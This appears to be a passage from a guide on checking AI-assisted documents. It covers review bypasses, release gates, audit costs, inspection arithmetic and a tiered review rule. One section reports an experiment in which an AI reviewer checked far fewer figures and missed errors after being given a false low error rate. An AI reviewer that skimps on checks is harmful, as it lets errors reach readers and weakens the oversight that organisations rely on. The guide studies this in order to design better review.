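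The correction rate is particularly easy to misread because the monthly counts are small and vary by chance. In the running example, a reviewer sees 400 citations a month, of which about 4 are defective. A reviewer who checks everything corrects about three of them on average, and one who skips half the documents corrects one or two. But in about one month out of six, the careful reviewer corrects at most one error, and in about one month out of five, the one who skips documents corrects three or more.

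A low correction rate can also mean that the author writes well or that the AI tool has improved. If reviewers make few corrections but find most of the seeded errors, the drafts are probably good. If they also miss most of the seeded errors, the problem is the review. A high correction rate doesn't prove that the reviewing is good, because bad drafts contain plenty of obvious errors.

### Documents that skip the review

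Reviewers can only catch errors in documents that reach them. Wingate's order went onto the docket without the usual review, and testing how well his clerks read documents would not have revealed that. If reviewers catch 80% of errors but 10% of documents bypass them, the organisation catches only 72%. In the running example, about 11 errors escape each month instead of 8.

Documents often bypass review because someone decides they are too urgent to wait, or releases a draft by mistake because it looks finished or is in the wrong folder. To find both kinds of bypass, the organisation can take the list of released documents it uses for spot audits and match each one to a completed review of the same version, dated before release. Any document without a match counts as a bypass, even if it was reviewed and then edited.

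A release gate prevents most of these cases. It is software that refuses to publish, file or send a document until the check is complete:

1. The reviewer approves a particular version, and the system stores a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents.
2. When someone tries to release a document, the gate calculates its fingerprint again.
3. If the two match and the log has no unresolved discrepancies, the gate lets the document through.
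4. If anyone has changed even a comma, the fingerprints differ and the document goes back to the reviewer, who can confine the new check to the changes.

A document's author shouldn't be able to enter its approval. A gate also controls only its own channel, so someone may still email a document it blocked. That is one reason to keep comparing released documents with completed reviews.

The gate can confirm that a record exists but can't show whether anyone did the check. It may even encourage box-ticking, since inventing a log entry becomes the quickest way to release an urgent document. Staff therefore need a legitimate way to release documents in an emergency.

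Hospitals use a similar arrangement, often called "break-glass" access, for restricted patient records. A doctor can open a record in an emergency but must give a reason, and the system flags the access for later inspection. For documents, a named manager other than the author would approve the exception. The record of the exception should state the reason, the time, and what was and wasn't checked. Even with 20 minutes left, a reviewer can usually confirm that the main sources exist and that the figures in the summary are right.

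The exception should open a task for a full check by the end of the next working day, with someone responsible for sending corrections. Where possible, the document should include a note that its review is incomplete. An organisation with few exceptions can audit all of them instead of a sample. In the running example, auditing all four exceptions a month would take three hours.

The auditor should also ask whether each emergency was real and whether anyone could have foreseen it. If one team accounts for most of the exceptions, or exceptions rise from 2% to 15% of releases, either the normal review takes too long or people have learned that they can avoid it by calling a release urgent.

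### Privacy and fairness to reviewers

Records of when people opened a source and how long they read are data about identifiable employees, so data protection law in the EU and the UK requires an employer to tell staff what it collects and why, and to collect no more than it needs. Access times from the document system are usually enough. Webcams and keystroke recording are much more intrusive and may add little. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, recording people on video improved their detection overall but did not reduce the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare.

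Seed results are far too uncertain to rank individuals each month. With 20 seeds a month and ten reviewers, each person gets two. A reviewer who normally finds 70% of errors will miss both 9% of the time. In a team of ten such reviewers, there is a 61% chance that at least one misses both seeds in a given month, and a manager might mistake that person for a poor reviewer. It is fairer to report monthly results for the whole team, give individuals their own results privately, and draw conclusions about a person only after many more seeds of similar difficulty.

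Time data can be unfair in other ways. Someone who knows the sources well reads faster, someone with dyslexia or a screen reader may take longer, and someone who works from printouts has little of their reading time recorded. A reviewer should see the data and have a chance to explain it before a manager acts on it.

Staff may also see seeded errors as traps, so it helps to announce the programme in advance. As with audits, the programme should cover managers too, and a missed seeded error should lead to training instead of punishment.

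## What each design costs and where to use it

Logs, second reviewers and audits all take working time, and any of them can turn into box-ticking if people don't get enough of it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a study of nurses at a Sydney children's hospital, provides one of the few measurements of that time. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Nurses completed 3,332 of the double-checks that hospital policy required, which took about 355 hours at that average, but these checks had no significant link with fewer errors. Both totals count the length of each check once, so the working time was twice as long if both nurses were busy throughout.

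Requiring an expert to review every AI draft limits how much time AI can save. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI draft of it. At those rates, even an instant and perfect AI system can't make the work more than 3.7 times as fast.

### What makes records expensive

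Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt (2020), in *Perspectives on Management Review Controls*, studied the cost of the management reviews that financial auditors have to test. They held 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and another eight interviews with the companies' auditors. The work had support from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body for auditors, and from a foundation linked to an association of finance executives.

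The companies' staff said excessive documentation was a leading cause of cost. They felt that auditors wanted a record of every detail of the data, the reasoning and the discussions. Because the reviews involved judgement, each detail led to more questions, and staff had to document the answers too. The burden was heavier for smaller companies, where hiring even a few extra people was a significant expense. Most interviewees still thought the law behind these reviews had improved financial reporting.

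The study reports opinions rather than measured hours, and people who have to write documentation have a reason to call it excessive. But a verification log could easily grow in the same way if reviewers have to explain their reasoning in it. An organisation can limit this by fixing the fields in advance and agreeing with its auditor on what counts as a sufficient entry. Fogarty and colleagues likewise recommend talking to auditors early, so that companies don't have to recreate records later.

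### When output outgrows the reviewers

Review takes a growing share of the work when AI speeds up writing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double code changes per engineer within a year. The average rose from 21.2 proposed changes a month per active developer to 44.3.

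The number of proposed changes at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these percentages and volumes cover the same months, the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

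Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, because a good change needs no comment.

Quality at the company did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and reviewers accepted AI-written changes as often as other changes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, and their review figures show a trend but don't prove what caused it.

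Other evidence on code review is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues examined public code from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they weighted the data by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues at their own company found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

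Suppose AI doubles output in the running example to 400 documents a month, with 80 defects, and reviewers still have 75 hours. They can properly check only a quarter of the documents, and 64 defects escape instead of 24. Logging every document would also take twice as long. Auditing ten documents would take no longer than before, but each document's chance of selection would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

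### The designs compared

The table applies the running example to each design, assuming 200 documents a month, 20 citations in each, and 40 defects in total. A real check takes 45 minutes and finds 80% of the defects in the document. An audit takes an hour per document, including 15 minutes to compare the log or other records and write up the result. The figures leave out training, software and time spent correcting errors, and they count only errors caught before release.

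| Design | Assumed effect | Extra hours a month | Escaped errors | Hours per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sign-off | Reviewers really check 50% of documents, which takes 75 hours | – | 24 | – |
| Verification log | Real checking rises to 90%. The log takes 15 minutes for each of the 200 documents | 110 | about 11 | 8.6 |
| Independent second reviewer | Each reviewer really checks 50%, and their misses are unrelated | 75 | about 14 | 7.8 |
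| 5% spot audit, strong response | Real checking rises to 80% | 55 | about 14 | 5.7 |
| 5% spot audit, weak response | Real checking rises to 55% | 17.5 | about 22 | 10.9 |

For comparison, if the reviewers simply checked every document, each extra error caught would take 4.7 hours. Each design adds to that time. Of the log's 110 hours, reviewers spend 60 checking and 50 filling in entries. The second reviewer spends half of the 75 hours on documents that the first has already checked.

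The ranking depends on how people respond to each design. The audit takes fewer hours per extra error caught than the second reviewer only if it raises real checking from 50% to more than 60% of documents. At 60%, both take 7.8 hours. Nobody has measured this response for people who review AI output, and the 80% and 55% in the table are guesses, as is the 90% assumed for the log. If a log raised real checking only to 60%, it would take about 20 hours per extra error caught.

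The time a log takes matters almost as much. If it takes five minutes per document instead of 15, and real checking stays at 90%, the time spent per error falls from 8.6 to 6.0 hours. An organisation can therefore save a lot of time by having software fill in the routine fields.

The design with the lowest cost per error may still leave too many errors. An audit with a strong response costs less per error than a log, but it leaves 14 errors and the log leaves 11. An organisation that can't tolerate 14 needs a more expensive design or a combination of designs.

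An organization can replace the guesses with its own figures by trying a design in one team for a few months and planting the same kinds of errors in that team's documents and a comparison team's. Until then, a small audit is a sensible first step. It takes ten hours a month and, if the auditor examines records of the checks, also shows how many documents reviewers skip.

### When a check is worth its cost

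The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for deciding whether a factory should inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it with three quantities: the share of parts that are defective (*p*), the cost of inspecting one part (*k*₁), and the cost of repairing a product that contains a defective part (*k*₂).

Without inspection, each part leads to an average repair cost of *p* × *k*₂. Inspection therefore pays when

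*p* > *k*₁ / *k*₂

If parts are equally likely to be defective and one is worth inspecting, they all are. The cheapest policy is therefore to inspect all of them or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 on testing each circuit, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing every circuit would save money if more than 1% were defective, but only 0.015% were. The company wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 per television. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. Checking every transaction would save money if more than 0.05% contained mistakes, and 0.1% did, so the store should check all of them.

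A factory that stops inspecting every part must still sample enough of them to know that quality is stable. Papadakis, a specialist in manufacturing quality, calls stability a critical assumption of the rule. He also describes factory processes that never improved enough to make full inspection unnecessary. AI-assisted work is often less stable than a factory process, which is also a problem for Dodge's sampling plan.

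Deming also assumed that a final test would catch every product with a bad part before it left the factory. AI-assisted documents have no such test, so any estimate of the damage from an error has to include its effects on readers. Reviewers also miss some defects. In the running example, an average document contains 0.2 defects, and a 45-minute check finds an average of 0.16. The check is worthwhile if an escaped error takes more than 0.75 / 0.16 = 4.7 hours to deal with. If better AI tools cut the defect rate from 1% to 0.2% of citations, that threshold would rise to more than 23 hours.

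### How long to check

Deming's rule covers only whether to inspect. Lijo's model covers how long to spend checking an AI draft. It assumes that a defect, if there is one, takes an average of κ minutes to find. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), so each extra minute adds less than the one before. A defect takes *R* minutes to repair if the worker finds it and causes a loss of *c* minutes if it escapes.

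At the start, one minute of checking has a chance of about *q*/κ of finding a defect, where *q* is the share of drafts that contain one. Finding it saves *c* − *R* minutes. The first minute therefore pays for itself only if *q* is above a threshold:

*t* = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is κ × ln(*q*/*t*). In Lijo's worked case, a defect takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain a defect, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes.

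In the model, a worker who knows the error rate and stops at the best moment lets defects through in 0.85% of drafts, whether 5% or 30% of drafts initially contained a defect. Better AI drafts make the work faster but don't make the released documents more accurate until the error rate falls below the threshold.

The 0.85% threshold applies to whole drafts. For drafts with 20 citations, it corresponds to about one defective citation in 2,300. The threshold also depends heavily on how long defects take to find. A reviewer who finds 80% of defects in 45 minutes, as in the running example, has a κ of about 28 minutes, which raises the threshold to 4.7% of drafts if Lijo's other costs stay the same. About 18% of the example's drafts contain a defect, so the best checking time under the model is roughly 38 minutes, a little less than the 45 assumed.

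In the model, over-trust can also look efficient. In the worked case, if more than 8.5% of drafts contain a defect, a worker who thinks the AI's error rate is a tenth of its real value finishes each draft about 12 minutes sooner. But the total time, including later repairs, is 33.5 minutes longer. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. A manager who tracks only time per document will therefore reward reviewers who trust the AI too much.

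Lijo is an independent researcher, and the paper is a preprint. Its only experiment used AI reviewers, so it is not evidence of how people behave. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up each figure. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so looking up all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

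In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. No errors got through review when the reviewer was told this rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of the 40 briefs (22.5%). Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help.

The instructions partly determine this result, because a reviewer that relies on the 3% and the stated costs should check nothing. The result still shows how much damage a false accuracy figure can do when a reviewer relies on it. The reviewer almost always checked all the figures or none, as Deming's rule would suggest, instead of gradually adjusting how many it checked. Lijo works on an AI product that the paper does not evaluate, and acknowledges substantial help from Claude with the paper.

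An organisation that wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below its threshold. In the worked case, that takes 352 audited drafts with no errors. At ten audits a month, this would take almost three years, and the organisation would probably have changed its AI tool long before then.

### A model rule with three tiers

Most organisations handle more than one kind of document, so a single level of review will be too much for some and too little for others. They can use the same arithmetic to decide how much review each kind needs. In the running example, with 15 minutes for the log, a first check takes about six hours per error caught. A second full check of the same document takes about 31 hours per error, because the first has already removed four-fifths of the defects. A first check is therefore worthwhile if an escaped error would waste about a working day, and a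 second if it would waste about a working week.

The rule below uses these boundaries. An organisation with different costs should recalculate them.

For all documents:

1. This rule covers every document that the organisation releases or acts on, whether or not anyone declares having used AI.
2. The author proposes a tier according to the harm an error could do, including harm to readers. A manager who is not the author confirms it. If they disagree, the stricter tier applies.

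For low-stakes, reversible work:

3. A document belongs here if someone could fully put right any error in less than a working day and nobody outside the organisation relies on it. Meeting notes and internal summaries are typical examples.
4. The author reads the document and runs an automated check that every cited source exists. The author does not have to sign anything or keep a log.

For ordinary external documents:

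5. A document belongs here if it fits neither of the other tiers.
6. A reviewer other than the author checks every citation against its source and fills in the log during the check. For quotations, figures and claims on which the conclusion depends, the reviewer copies the supporting passage. For other citations, the source, page and result are enough.
7. The reviewer searches for omissions and records the search terms and results.

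For irreversible or high-stakes work:

8. A document belongs here if an error would take more than a working week to put right or if nobody could fully undo its effects. Court filings, clinical letters and decisions about a person's benefits, home or liberty always belong here.
9. Two reviewers each check the whole document against its sources and keep separate logs. Neither sees the other's findings until both have finished.
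10. Before reading the draft, one of them lists what a complete document should contain.
11. Either reviewer can stop the release. A named senior person who is not the author settles disagreements and writes down the reasons.

For managers and auditors:

12. An approval covers one version of a document. Someone must check any later change before release.
13. In an emergency, a named manager may release a document before its review is complete. A reviewer finishes the check by the end of the next working day.
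14. Each month, someone outside the team draws 5% of released documents at random and checks them and their logs against the sources. For the first three months, the share is 20%.
15. If an audit finds a skipped check or an invented log entry, the auditor examines the reviewer's other documents. Reviewers who report their own missed errors face no penalty.
16. Managers allow an hour for each logged review of a typical document. If reviewers run out of hours, the organisation delays documents and does not move them to a lighter tier.
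17. The organisation measures how many errors its reviewers catch and reconsiders the tiers once a year and after every major change of AI tool.

Organisations will find Clause 16 the hardest to keep. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and setting targets for how much and how thoroughly people review. Otherwise, reviewers under pressure make those decisions themselves, without telling anyone, as they approve each change.

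Suppose 80 of the 200 documents in the running example are low-stakes, 100 are ordinary and 20 are high-stakes. If reviewers really check 90% of the ordinary documents and all of the high-stakes ones, and an existence check takes five minutes, the rule takes about 149 hours a month, including audits, compared with 185 hours for keeping a log for every document.

About six errors remain in the ordinary and high-stakes documents, compared with about 14 under bare sign-off. Up to 16 more remain in the low-stakes documents, so the total could be about 22, close to the 24 under bare sign-off. An organisation that reports only the total would miss the improvement in the ordinary and high-stakes documents.

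The main weakness of a tiered rule is that people have a reason to choose the lightest tier. Auditors should therefore include documents from the low-stakes tier in their random samples and check whether each one belonged there. An internal summary can become high-stakes when someone copies it into a court filing, and the filing then needs its own full review.

### Offices without a second reviewer

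A sole practitioner or a very small office can't follow clauses 6 and 9 as written. Pretending to do so is worse than admitting it. A small office has several more honest options:

- It can exchange reviews with another office. Each reads the other's high-stakes documents under a confidentiality agreement. For two documents a month, this takes about two hours.
- It can pay an outside reviewer for high-stakes work only.
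- The author can do the check on a later day, starting from the sources and writing a full log. Time away from the draft may help, but the author may repeat a misunderstanding.
- It can use an AI checker to flag problems, with the author opening the sources and looking for omissions.
- It can decline to use AI for documents whose errors nobody could undo, or limit AI to tasks such as editing text the author wrote.

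An exchange or a paid reviewer is the best choice for irreversible work, because neither depends on the author spotting their own mistake. For ordinary documents, a delayed check with a log is probably enough. One person who handles 20 documents a month can check and log them all in 20 hours and, if they contain four defects, catch about three.

An outsider can also audit a few logs once or twice a year to see whether they have become a formality.

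### Would cheaper checking do more?

Some would object that all of these designs add reviewing time, when the organisation should instead make each check quicker. If every claim linked to the exact passage in its source, and software confirmed that each source existed, reviewers could check far more in the same time. Lijo's model supports this view. Halving κ in the running example from 28 to 14 minutes cuts the recommended check from about 38 minutes to 29, and the share of documents released with a defect from 4.7% to 2.4%. No experiment has yet tested this prediction.

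Links could outperform every design in the table by a wide margin. If they reduced a real check from 45 minutes to 25, reviewers could check all 200 documents in about 83 hours, only eight more than under bare sign-off, and 8 errors would escape instead of 24.

The calculation assumes that reviewers use the time they save to check more documents. If they still check only half the documents, the organisation saves 33 hours and the same 24 errors escape. Quicker checks make skipping less tempting, so a smaller audit penalty is enough to deter it. But the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment had a lookup tool that went straight to the right line of the filing, and it still checked almost nothing when it believed errors were rare.

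Automated checks can also displace human ones, as may have happened at the company He and colleagues studied. A reviewer who sees a clean report on whether the sources exist may assume the rest of the document is fine too.

Adding links by hand can also take authors about as much time as the reviewers save. At a minute per citation, 4,000 citations take 67 hours a month. Links take little extra time when the author saves each one while doing the research or when the AI tool supplies them, though the reviewer then has to confirm that each passage the tool supplies is the right one.

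The objection is right that an organisation should require links and automated existence checks before it pays for second reviewers, because the links and checks also make the log, the second review and the audit quicker. But the organisation still needs a log or an audit to find out whether anyone opens the links.
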